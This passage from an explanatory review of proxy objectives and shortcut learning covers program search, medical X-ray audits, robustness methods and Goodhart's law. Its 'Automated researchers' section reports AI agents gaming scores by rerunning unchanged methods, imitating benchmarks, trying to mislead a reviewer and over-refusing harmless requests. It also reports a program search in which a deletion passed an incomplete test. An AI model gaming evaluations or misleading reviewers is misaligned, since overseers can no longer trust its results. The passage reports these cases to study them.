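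In five runs of 500 rounds each from the older starting program, the search never used any of those three signals, although the program's documentation listed them. Poudel and colleagues conclude that this kind of search refines a program locally and rarely reaches a very different design. A small open model did all the rewriting, and a stronger one might have reached such designs.

A longer run from an older design, with the three signals now required as inputs to the program, did find a formula that combined them. It scored 90.7 on part of the benchmark. Within 200 rounds, the search replaced it with a program that scored 95.6, the same as using no compression. The new program had lost the short expression that picks out the most important tokens, so it kept all of them. The scoring code did not check how many tokens remained, so a deletion had satisfied an incomplete test, as with most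 of GenProg's patches. Two earlier runs had ended with the same fault. When the researchers corrected the programs from those runs, their scores fell from 95.6 to 68.2 and 27.0.

The researchers' final program also depends on what RULER measures. On RULER, it beat the existing methods it was compared with whenever at least 75% of the cache had to be removed. On a benchmark of long-document understanding, however, it scored 0.187, while an existing method scored 0.264.

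### Automated researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, describes AI agents that searched for training methods instead of finished programs. Each team of five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one of ten problems in small open models, such as deception, sycophancy or compliance with disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks). An agent wrote a training program and trained the model with it, a separate system scored the trained model, and the whole team could see the results.

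The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each one, the evaluator measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed. It then took the geometric mean, which is zero if any one benchmark shows no improvement. The agents knew the benchmarks' names but never saw the test questions. For all ten problems, the top method also improved the model on a held-out benchmark that the agents didn't know about.

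Using several benchmarks appears to have been important. When a team working on prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model processes) optimised for a single benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two benchmarks the team had not used, the same method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other.

Chen and colleagues repeated this experiment on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, each scored on a different benchmark. Every team improved its score on its own benchmark, but the average change on the other benchmarks was close to zero. Refusing more requests of every kind was an effective proxy. On one benchmark, the methods that a separate check rejected for refusing too much closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for the methods it accepted. In the most extreme case, the model answered 6% of harmless requests.

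In the main study, a monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 proposed methods (2.4%) for cheating, and the researchers excluded them. In 26 of these cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score through random variation, which is the simplest form of reusing a validation set. One of these reruns was the only flagged entry to reach the top three on any leaderboard. Most of the other 13 cases were deliberate attempts to imitate a benchmark or mislead the reviewer.

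Even without such reruns, the highest of about 150 noisy scores tends to be too high. This complicates a comparison with 28 human researchers, who submitted 30 ideas for seven of the problems. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, but the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

In a further test, another AI model held conversations designed to provoke the bad behaviour and rated the worst response from 1 to 10, with lower being safer. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard 5.4, and the winner 5.7. On prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. In both cases, the method from the middle of the leaderboard achieved almost all of the benefit. The researchers tested only four methods per problem, too few to establish whether the benefit levels off.

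In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 searched for training data to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best result scored 65% on a behavioural audit covering all ten problems, compared with 72% for the released model. The search had optimised directly for this audit score, so the 65% is not a held-out result.

The main study also rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but small samples made this a weak test. On an instruction-following benchmark, it rejected a method only if the model's score fell by more than about 11 to 13 points. All ten winning models scored lower on that benchmark than before, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, and all ten passed.

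## Audits of trained predictors in medicine and science

A GPU kernel can be tested in a held-out setting just by changing the input size, but a network that reads X-rays is usually tested at a new hospital, where the patients, machines and staff habits all change at once. A drop in accuracy there could have many causes, so auditors also try to identify the proxy, ideally by breaking its correlation with the label while changing nothing else.

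### Recognising the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. They used training images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and kept 3,807 images from Indiana for an external test. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

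A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two sources combined, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Its AUC on the Indiana images was 0.815. The combined AUC is higher than those for each source because, in about 73% of the pairs of images that it compares, the image with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the one without is from the NIH. The reverse is true in fewer than 2% of pairs. A rule that ranked images only by hospital, without using anything in the image, had an AUC of 0.861.

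To use this rule, a network has to recognise the hospital. Zech and colleagues trained another network to do so, and it correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of the test images from each of the two sources. Technicians place a metal token in the corner of an X-ray to mark left or right, and the tokens differ between hospitals. But the token was not essential, since most regions of an NIH image were enough alone to identify its source.

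The team then tested the explanation directly by drawing five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the sources.

| Pneumonia rate, NIH | Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | AUC, same two sources | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
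| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

With equal rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as on the original sources. Unequal rates raised its score on the original sources but not in Indiana. Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the Indiana figures are uncertain by roughly 0.09 either way, and the apparent decline in the last column could be chance. The gap between the last two columns, however, was statistically significant in all four unequal versions.

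The main experiment's score fell from 0.931 on the pooled test to 0.815 on Indiana's images because the pooled test had overstated the network's ability to read X-rays. That ability had not collapsed, since the network ranked Indiana's images about as well as it ranked those of either training hospital taken separately.

Training and testing at a single hospital would not remove the problem. A network distinguished portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department with no errors in 6,254 test images, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers noticed only when they looked through the images that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and the emergency department's images had inverted colours.

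### A dataset without counterexamples

In the pneumonia data, each hospital had patients with and without the disease. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups trained detectors on data whose positive and negative images came from different sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such a detector in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020). Its positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays that volunteers had gathered from scientific papers and websites, and all its negative images came from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the label perfectly.

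The detector did very well on new images from these sources but lost half of its predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain. The Spanish images may have been harder to classify, because published X-rays tend to show obvious disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests and some of those patients may have had normal-looking lungs. But the gap remained when DeGrave and colleagues counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

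Maps of the most influential pixels highlighted the lungs in some images, but also the left-or-right markers, the image edges and the shoulders. The researchers then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The detector's predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. When they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size as a control, at most four had as large an effect. Moving the shoulders of a negative image to its top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, raised the predicted odds about 700-fold.

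These are single examples, but they change one feature and leave the lungs unchanged, which isn't possible in a test at another hospital. The researchers had expected fewer such differences in the Valencian dataset, which was drawn from one region. However, its positive and negative cases came from separate collections, and a detector trained on it also did badly on the first dataset.

### Diet from a knee X-ray

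Training a network to predict an implausible target can expose a proxy without data from a second hospital. In 2024, Hill and colleagues trained a network to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided refried beans. It reached an AUC of 0.63, and a similar network reached 0.73 for avoiding beer. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026) describes the accuracy for beans as moderate and notes that the network came with heat maps that seemed to show where in the knee the evidence was.

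It is implausible that eating beans leaves a mark on the knee, so the network more likely picked up traits that an X-ray reveals and that correlate with diet, such as a patient's sex or the clinic that took the image. Such a correlation may be real and hold for new patients, unlike the chance patterns that networks can find in random numbers, a risk the same article describes. Studies with more plausible targets call for caution because, if the target had been a disease, readers might have accepted the same AUC and heat maps as evidence of a newly discovered sign in the bone.

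### Two networks with similar accuracy

A study of metal alloys published in October 2026 compared a network that relied on a proxy with one that did not. The target was the proportion of each of the two crystal structures, alpha and beta, in the titanium alloy Ti–6Al–4V. When X-rays pass through a crystal, they reinforce one another at certain angles, which depend on the spacing between layers of atoms, and produce peaks called Bragg reflections. The alpha and beta structures have peaks at different angles.

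According to Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates*, Redad Mehdi and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University took two networks pretrained on ordinary photographs, trained one further on simulated diffraction patterns, then fine-tuned both on the same 250 experimental patterns. Both were highly accurate in conventional tests. Robustness tests and attention maps showed that the network not trained on simulations relied on background texture and pixel noise, while the other relied on the Bragg reflections.

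Radar Digital gives no accuracy figures, so the size of the difference under the robustness tests is unclear. The comparison is still useful as a case of underspecification, because the experimental data and the ordinary test score did not determine which rule a network learned. The simulations presumably helped because their peaks followed from the crystal structure and their backgrounds lacked the laboratory's accidental clues.

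### Choosing an optimisation algorithm

Tanaka and colleagues tested their model for choosing between two optimisation algorithms, BIPOP CMA-ES and Adaptive Nelder–Mead, by stretching the problems' values, which affects neither algorithm. They reran both algorithms on 240 stretched problems and found the same win rates as on the originals, so the fall in the model's R² from 0.85 to 0.23 was entirely the model's error. An audit of an X-ray model can't isolate the hospital's effect this way, because moving a patient to another hospital also changes other parts of the image.

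The model had 59 features of each problem, computed from 500 sampled points. Stretching cannot affect 36 of them, but the model also relied on the other 23. On four more random stretchings, R² was even lower, between −0.04 and 0.13. Doubling the training data with more problems of the original kind still left R² on stretched problems at or below 0.27.

A search for the best set of features would have made the wrong choice here.

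| Features computed from | R², ordinary problems | R², stretched problems |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Ranks of the values | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Both | about 0.85 | at most 0.25 |

The last row shows that supplying the sound features was not enough, because the model still used the others when they were available.

Tanaka and colleagues also defined core and spurious features formally. If c is the core part of the input, s the spurious part and y the answer, then

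P(y | c, s) ≠ P(y | c) in training, and P(y | c, s) = P(y | c) in use.

A model learns a shortcut if it relies on s. The pneumonia network did this, with s being the hospital an image came from. Among training images with similar lungs, those from Mount Sinai were more likely to have a pneumonia label. The Indiana images all came from one source, so the source could not help predict which of them had that label.

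This definition of a shortcut is narrower than that of a proxy. It covers cases where even an ideal learner would use the spurious feature to raise its training score. In the planted Boolean experiments, the core feature determined every label, so the spurious feature added no information once the core feature was known. A network that followed the spurious feature was therefore using a proxy, but not a shortcut.

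The 240 test problems were new versions of the same 24 functions in the training data. Other researchers had argued that this kind of test measures how well a model identifies the function. When Tanaka and colleagues left whole functions out of the training data, the median R² was −0.16 or lower for every set of features, which is worse than always predicting the average. Much of the original accuracy may therefore have come from recognising the function, much as the pneumonia network recognised the hospital. The evidence also comes from only one pair of algorithms, and the comparison with a model that had only the 36 unaffected features became inconclusive when the statistical analysis allowed for a different choice of functions.

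### Proxies that audits miss

A successful intervention, such as the marker swap, is strong evidence that a model uses a proxy, but a model that passes an audit may still use one. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals. If either correlates with COVID-19 at both the original and new hospitals, a detector can use it and still pass an external test.

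Routine medical care can create proxies that work in almost every setting. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026), which describes software for detecting shortcuts, lists drains as a documented proxy for the condition. A network that relies on drains could do well at any hospital but miss the untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

Another common test is to cover part of an image. If a network still detects a disease when the relevant organ is hidden, it must be using something else. *Mask of Truth* (2025) found strong evidence of this for chest X-rays, but its accuracy tests revealed no shortcut in detecting glaucoma from photographs of the back of the eye. The paper warns that heat maps can't rule out shortcuts either, because a network may use the wrong feature within the right region.

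*RoentMod* (2026) edits an X-ray that shows no disease so that it shows one, then measures how a model's scores for other diseases change. In existing models, adding one disease raised the scores for others. Some of this increase may be reasonable, since diseases often occur together, but a model meant to report each finding separately should not infer one from another.

The other tool, G-AUDIT, examines a dataset before anyone trains a model on it. According to The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration built it to find attributes that could mislead a model. In a set of medical images, the riskiest attributes were the images' height, width and year of collection. In health records labelled for stigmatising language, the clinical specialty posed a greater risk than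 the patient's sex or race on several tasks. The audit identifies shortcuts that a model could learn from the data, but a particular model may not use them.

These audits don't show how common proxies are among medical predictors. Researchers tend to audit models they already suspect, and finding a proxy makes a more interesting paper than finding none. Zech, DeGrave and Tanaka also trained the models they audited, so their results concern ways of building a predictor, not a sample of products in use. Zech and colleagues found significantly worse performance at outside hospitals in three of five comparisons. The other two both relied on Indiana's 39 pneumonia cases, which were too few to detect a modest drop. Estimating the overall rate would require running the same tests on a random sample of deployed predictors.

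### Labels that measure the wrong thing

Sometimes the label itself is the proxy. Part of Mount Sinai's high pneumonia rate came from its labelling software, which counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. A network that predicted these labels perfectly would reproduce the radiologists' writing habits along with their findings.

In the best-known case, American health systems used software to choose patients for extra care. The target was a patient's need for care, but the software predicted the patient's future health costs. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed that cost understated the needs of Black patients. Because Black patients had less access to care, the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients.

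Obermeyer and colleagues found the error by comparing the software's scores with a separate measure of health. An ordinary held-out test could not have revealed it, because the software predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. At the score that led to automatic enrolment in the care programme, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8. Giving equally ill patients the same chance of enrolment would have raised the Black share of those enrolled from 17.7% to 46.5%.

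Training on more records of the same kind would only have brought the predictions closer to cost. When the researchers instead trained a new model to predict the number of active chronic conditions, the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group was nearly twice as large as with a model trained to predict cost.

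## Tests and interventions that expose or displace a proxy

Obermeyer and colleagues displaced a proxy by training on a better label. When the labels are already right, the remedy depends on why the search selected the proxy. A test in a held-out setting may show that the selected rule is wrong, but the search will keep proposing similar rules unless that failure also changes the score.

### Counterexample-guided synthesis

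If the data contain no counterexamples, the most direct remedy is to find some and add them. *Counterexample-guided synthesis* automates this and puts Angluin's equivalence query to practical use. *CounterExample Guided Neural Synthesis* (2020) describes it as a loop:

1. The search proposes a program that meets the specification on the current examples.
2. A checker looks for an input, among all possible inputs, on which the program violates the specification.
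3. If there is no such input, the program is exact and the loop ends.
4. Otherwise, the checker returns the input it found, the search adds it to the examples, and the loop repeats.

The checker is typically a logic solver, which either finds values that satisfy a set of conditions or proves that none exist, so it doesn't have to try the inputs one by one.

For the sorted lists, suppose a rule can be any set of comparisons between an earlier and a later number in the list, joined by "and". The search always proposes one of the shortest rules that fit its examples. It starts with two examples, 12345 (sorted) and 54321 (not sorted).

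| Round | Proposed rule | Unsorted orders wrongly accepted | Counterexample returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First smaller than last | 59 of 119 | 21345 |
| 2 | First smaller than second | 59 of 119 | 13245 |
| 3 | First three numbers rise | 19 of 119 | 12435 |
| 4 | First four numbers rise | 4 of 119 | 12354 |
| 5 | All five numbers rise | 0 of 119 | None |

Each of these counterexamples has only one pair out of order, so only one comparison can reject it. To rule out every wrong rule in this search space, the examples must include all four such lists. If lists were drawn at random, with half of them sorted, it would take about 496 draws on average to get all four. The checker could also have refuted the first rule with 43215, but six comparisons reject that list, so it would have narrowed the search less.

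*Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications* (2016) explains that the loop must end when the inputs and candidates are finite strings of bits, because each round excludes at least one candidate. In an infinite search space, the loop may never end. For example, if lists can have any length, a search might try "the first two numbers rise", "the first three numbers rise" and so on, and the checker could refute each rule with a longer list. *Are There Good Mistakes?* (2014) found that always returning the smallest counterexample does not make the loop succeed in any search space where it would otherwise fail.

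The loop needs a checker with access to the target in some form. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015) describes the original version, in which the specification was a reference program and the search filled the gaps in a partly written program. Some checkers can find counterexamples but cannot prove that none remain, so a loop that uses one may still end with a proxy. Gallego's kernel searches started from working kernels that could have served as references. Comparing outputs against those references in many random settings would probably have caught the wrong constant in the table-lookup kernel, though not the kernels that were merely slow.

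### Labelling the inputs on which candidates disagree

For many targets, such as whether a photograph shows a waterbird, no program can act as the checker, but a person can label individual inputs. To use the person's time well, the search can keep several high-scoring candidates, run them all on unlabelled inputs, and ask the person to label the inputs on which they disagree. This is called *query by committee*. At least one candidate is wrong about each of these inputs, so every correct label eliminates at least one candidate.

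When all the unsorted examples are reversed lists, ten single comparisons classify every example correctly. Nine of them accept 12354, so labelling that list as unsorted eliminates them. The remaining one, "fourth smaller than fifth", wrongly accepts 21345, so labelling that list as unsorted eliminates it too. After these two labels, no single comparison fits all the examples, and the search has to try longer rules.

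The method misses any error that all the candidates share. "First smaller than last", "first smaller than second" and "first four numbers rise" all accept 12354, so a search that kept only these three would never test it. The method would also miss a structural defect shared by networks that differ only in their random starting weights.

Another approach is to create the informative inputs, as Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) did with *counterfactual knowledge distillation* in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*. One of their tests used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which few blond people are men, so a classifier for blond hair can use gender as a proxy. An image generator changes a picture of a blond woman just enough for the classifier to answer "not blond". Sometimes the result is a blond man. A teacher compares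 the two pictures and decides that the hair is still blond, and the classifier is retrained with the new picture labelled "blond".

Nobody has to suspect in advance that gender is the proxy. The share of altered pictures that the teacher accepts as real changes of hair colour also helps engineers choose among retrained classifiers when the validation set has the same spurious correlation as the training set. But a person cannot easily judge thousands of pictures. For large experiments, Bender and colleagues suggest that the teacher be a model trained on data without the correlation, but engineers often lack such data.

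### Giving more weight to rare counterexamples

Some datasets contain counterexamples, but so few that getting them right barely improves the score. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built the Waterbirds images to study this problem in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). Of the 4,795 training images, 3,498 show landbirds on land and 1,057 show waterbirds on water. Only 184 show landbirds on water and 56 show waterbirds on land, so the background doesn't match the label in 5% of the images. An ordinary network reached 97.3% accuracy on average, but its *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy in any of the four groups, was 60.0%.

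*Group DRO*, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, is a form of group reweighting. It replaces the average training error with the average error in the worst group,

max over groups g of (1/n_g) Σ error(x, y),

where the sum runs over the n_g training examples in group g. Unlike boosting, this method raises the weight of whole groups, so someone must first label the background of every training image.

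Reweighting alone was unreliable. A large network can memorise all 56 waterbirds on land, leaving almost no training error in any group, so reweighting makes little difference. Worst-group accuracy rose to 76.9% on Waterbirds but stayed at 41.1% on CelebA. A much stronger penalty on large network weights, which limits memorisation, raised these figures to 84.6% and 86.7%. With the same penalty but no reweighting, the Waterbirds figure fell to 21.3%, because training favoured average accuracy at the expense of the rare groups.

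In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) did without background labels for the training images. They trained a first network briefly, collected the training examples it got wrong, and trained a second network on data in which those examples appeared many times. On Waterbirds, the first network misclassified 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, which made up 19.1% of its errors but only 1.2% of the training data.

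The two-pass method still needs labels for the proxy in the validation set, because its results depend heavily on settings such as how long to train the first network. The method scored 86.7% on the worst group in Waterbirds when Liu and colleagues chose the settings by worst-group accuracy, but only 62.5% when they chose by average accuracy. An ordinary network tuned for the worst group scored 72.6%. A small number of labels was enough, as the method scored 86.9% with 119 labelled validation images, though the score fell to 76.0% with half as many.

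### Retraining the last layer

A network may compute the core feature but give it too little weight in its final answer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this with a version of Waterbirds that had no counterexamples in the training data. The network's worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images, but 94% when the birds appeared on a plain grey background. It could evidently recognise the birds, but the background outweighed them in its answer. Part of this ability probably came from earlier training on other photographs, without which networks fail on Waterbirds.

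One remedy, last-layer retraining, keeps the trained network but replaces its last layer with one fitted to a small dataset in which all four groups are the same size. Qiu and colleagues' Boolean experiments suggest why this works. In their parity task, the average last-layer weight on units for the core feature was 1.58 times that on units for the spurious feature before retraining, and 57 times after retraining on balanced data.

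The table gives the results that Kirichenko and colleagues compiled for the main methods.

| Method | Where it needs labels for the proxy | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nowhere | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation set | 86.7% | 93.3% | 81.1% | 88.0% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |
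| Last-layer retraining | Validation set, also used for retraining | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |

Every method lowered average accuracy, which Kirichenko and colleagues calculated with the groups in the same proportions as in the training data. The background helps predict the label in those proportions, so a search that ranked these networks by average accuracy would pick the one that relies most on this proxy.

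The gains do not always carry over to real data. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tried last-layer retraining on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They concluded that it can help the worst group but leaves the network susceptible to spurious correlations.

### When the proxy is not learned first

Two-pass training assumes that the network learns the spurious feature before the core feature, so that its early errors are mostly counterexamples. Qiu and colleagues tested this assumption with two datasets in which the spurious feature was almost as hard to learn as the core feature. One was their harder Boolean staircase task. The other joined a photograph of a cat or dog (the core feature) to a photograph of a car or truck (the spurious feature), which matched the label 95% of the time.

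Qiu and colleagues measured how well the counterexamples each method identified overlapped with the true ones. They divided the number of examples in both sets by the number in either, so a perfect match would score 1. On both datasets the overlap stayed below 0.5 however long the first network trained, because the network was learning both features at once and its errors were a mixture. They then trained a second network with extra weight on the best set of suspected counterexamples. Its worst-group accuracy was 42% on the staircase task and 53% on the photographs, about the same as guessing.

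Retraining the last layer on balanced data did better because it does not require guessing which examples are counterexamples. Accuracy on balanced inputs rose from 78% to 81% on the staircase task and from about 69% to 78% on the photographs. Networks trained without the spurious correlation reached 88% and 85%, so a large part of the loss remained. Two-pass methods did well at finding the counterexamples in simpler tasks such as parity, but there the spurious feature is far easier than the target, so their success is weak evidence that they would work on a proxy nearly as complex as the target.

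### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use these methods as baselines. In *SAGE* (2026), last-layer retraining scored 72.8% on the worst group of the image dataset MetaShift, compared with 64.6% for Just Train Twice and 73.5% for DISC, a newer method that needs no labels for the proxy.

Fazla and Hashemi's method also needs no such labels. A first network gives extra weight to the examples it already fits best, which exaggerates its reliance on the proxy. A second network then learns what the first one did not learn. Examples the first network fits badly are probably counterexamples. The method selects a tenth of the training data, starting with those examples, and trains an ordinary network on it. The table shows the worst-group accuracies that Fazla and Hashemi report, some of which they took from earlier papers.

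| Method | Waterbirds | Colored MNIST | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, with balanced classes | 81.2% | 56.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 58.7% | 74.1% | 71.3% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.0% | 74.0% | – | – |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.1% | 74.2% | 75.2% | 77.5% |
| Ordinary training on the selected tenth | 91.9% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 84.3% |

The new method matches the older ones on Waterbirds and beats them on the other three datasets. However, the theory behind it depends on the assumption that the network learns the spurious feature first, and the four datasets don't include the harder ones from Qiu and colleagues. Ordinary training has scored from 60.0% to 81.2% on the worst group in Waterbirds, depending on how researchers balanced the classes and chose the settings, so a reported gain may also partly reflect a weak baseline.

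Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared methods under harsher conditions: little data, a very strong spurious correlation, and the same correlation in the validation set. Methods based on explanations of a network's decisions generally beat Group DRO and last-layer retraining, and counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent. Delzer and Bender both helped develop that method, so the test is not independent. They also applied Group DRO to a network that already relied on the proxy, whereas engineers normally use it from the start of training.

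Delzer and Bender could not reliably choose settings for any method because the validation set had so few counterexamples. An automatic tool for finding the groups also performed poorly when the features were complex or the groups were very unequal.

### Updating a weak evaluator

Sometimes a search settles on a proxy because it uses a fast evaluator in place of a slow test. Testing a battery-charging schedule on physical cells takes about four days, for example, so engineers may train a model on a few real results and use it to rank the other candidates. The model's errors grow as the search moves towards unfamiliar candidates. *Janus* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with variants of a fluorescent protein. As the search moved away from the natural sequence, a fixed evaluator's scores rose to about 5.6 while the measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9.

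One remedy is to keep the search close to familiar candidates, much as engineers regularise a language model towards a reference policy. Janus instead updates the evaluator. A language model uses background knowledge of the field to write evaluators as short programs, and Janus fits their constants to the real results so far. Janus favours evaluators that rank the best tested candidates at the top, and gives each evaluator more weight on the kinds of candidate where its earlier selections performed well.

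To decide which candidates get a real test, Janus ranks them by

w₁pq + w₂pu + w₃n,

where p is the predicted chance that the candidate is valid, q its predicted quality, u the uncertainty of that prediction and n the candidate's novelty. The w's are fixed weights. Uncertainty is higher when the evaluators disagree, so this resembles query by committee with an expensive experiment in place of a person. Janus also sends some unranked candidates for testing, in case all the evaluators share an error. Only candidates that pass a real test can win or serve as parents for new ones.

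Liu and colleagues compared Janus with a similar search that had no evaluators that take little compute. To reach 99% of that search's final improvement, Janus needed 32 real tests instead of 82 on battery charging, 100 instead of 222 on managing network queues, and 40 instead of 48 on an optical device. It needed 3 instead of 15 on controlling a chemical reactor, and 5 instead of 29 on restocking perishable goods. The average reduction in real tests was 59.1%. When Janus could not evolve new evaluators, its final improvement over the starting program fell from 656% to 430% on the optical device and from 6.0% to 5.2% on the network task. These are averages of only a few runs, and the optical device results varied widely.

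Janus used 1.8 to 4.5 times as many language-model tokens per real test. The extra tokens are worthwhile when a test takes days, but not when it takes milliseconds. With a weaker language model, Janus did worse than the simpler search when averaged over the course of the battery task, although it finished slightly ahead.

The "real" tests in these experiments were simulations. For batteries, a program simulated 30 charging cycles at each of three temperatures and estimated lifetime from the early loss of capacity. Janus can correct an evaluator that uses less compute when its results differ from this simulation's, but it cannot detect a charging schedule that scores well because of an error in the simulation.

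### What the methods cannot supply

None of these methods can find a target that the search space does not contain, although the counterexample loop reveals the problem if no rule in the space fits all the examples it has collected. Reweighting a network that cannot express the target may only replace errors in one group with errors in another.

Last-layer retraining is similarly limited to what the earlier layers compute. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on images made of two joined halves, one of which showed a simple digit that always matched the label. When the other half showed clothing or a second digit, retraining the last layer on balanced data recovered the feature in that half well. It did not recover the feature well when that half showed a car or truck, which is much harder to recognise.

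Methods that use groups also need someone to identify the proxy. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) notes that they require group labels during training or validation and assume that the relevant groups are known. Labelling the backgrounds in Waterbirds, for example, does not address a proxy in the birds' poses. Adding more suspected proxies soon makes the groups too small. Two classes and five yes-or-no proxies give 64 groups, so Waterbirds would have an average of 75 training images per group, and the rarest combinations might have none.

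Counterexample-guided synthesis, query by committee and Janus can work when nobody has identified the proxy, but they need access to the target through a checker, a person or a real test. Fazla and Hashemi's method doesn't need an identified proxy either, and it needs no further access to the target once the training labels exist. But it depends on the proxy being easier to learn than the target, which nobody can confirm in advance for a proxy they have not identified.

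## What happens when a correlated proxy becomes the objective

Most of the proxies so far were used to judge inputs they had not influenced. A proxy becomes more dangerous when someone uses it to decide which inputs to produce. On the half-sorted lists, about 96% of the lists that "first smallest and last largest" accepts are sorted. Suppose someone rewards a program for turning shuffled lists into lists that this rule accepts, with a small penalty for each swap. The program can move the smallest number to the front and the largest to the end, then stop. The rule accepts every list the program produces, but the middle three numbers are still in random order, so only one list in six is sorted. The same rule's disagreement rate has risen from 2.1% to 83.3%.

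### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a paper on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it to control something. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its usual wording in 1997: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

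*Regressional* Goodhart affects every imperfect measure, because selecting for a high score also selects for the gap between the score and the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates will probably play better than average, but their skill won't be as exceptional as their height.

In *extremal* Goodhart, selection reaches values at which nobody has checked the relationship between the proxy and the target. Suppose a search for the x with the largest sine uses the earlier polynomial x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 as its score. The polynomial fits sin x well only near zero, but the search would keep increasing x. At x = 10 the polynomial is about 677, while the sine is −0.54.

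*Causal* Goodhart occurs when an intervention raises the measure without improving the target. For example, a teacher who changes the marks on a test raises the scores without anyone learning more. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a similar problem with chatbot answers. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a scoring model may learn to give longer answers higher scores. Optimising that score then produces longer answers that are no better.

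*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. In a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras and killed them to collect it.

The kinds often occur together, and they differ in how much damage they do. Regressional Goodhart is unavoidable, but it is often mild.

### Picking the best of a million

Suppose a search ranks candidates by a proxy score M that has a correlation of 0.9 with the target value G. Both are normally distributed, and both are measured in standard deviations from their averages. The expected target value of a candidate with score m is then

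E[G | M = m] = 0.9m.

One candidate in a million scores above 4.75 on the proxy, so the winner among about a million has an expected target value of 0.9 × 4.75, or about 4.3. Its actual value typically differs from this by about √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.44. If the search could rank candidates by the target itself, the winner's target value would be about 4.75, so using the proxy loses a tenth of the possible gain.

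Searching more candidates still helps. The best of about a thousand has a score near 3.1 and an expected target value of 2.8. *Embedded Agency* calls regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to beat, because Bayesian reasoning can correct for it. Here, multiplying the score by 0.9 gives an unbiased estimate of the target value but doesn't change the ranking.

### When extreme errors are common

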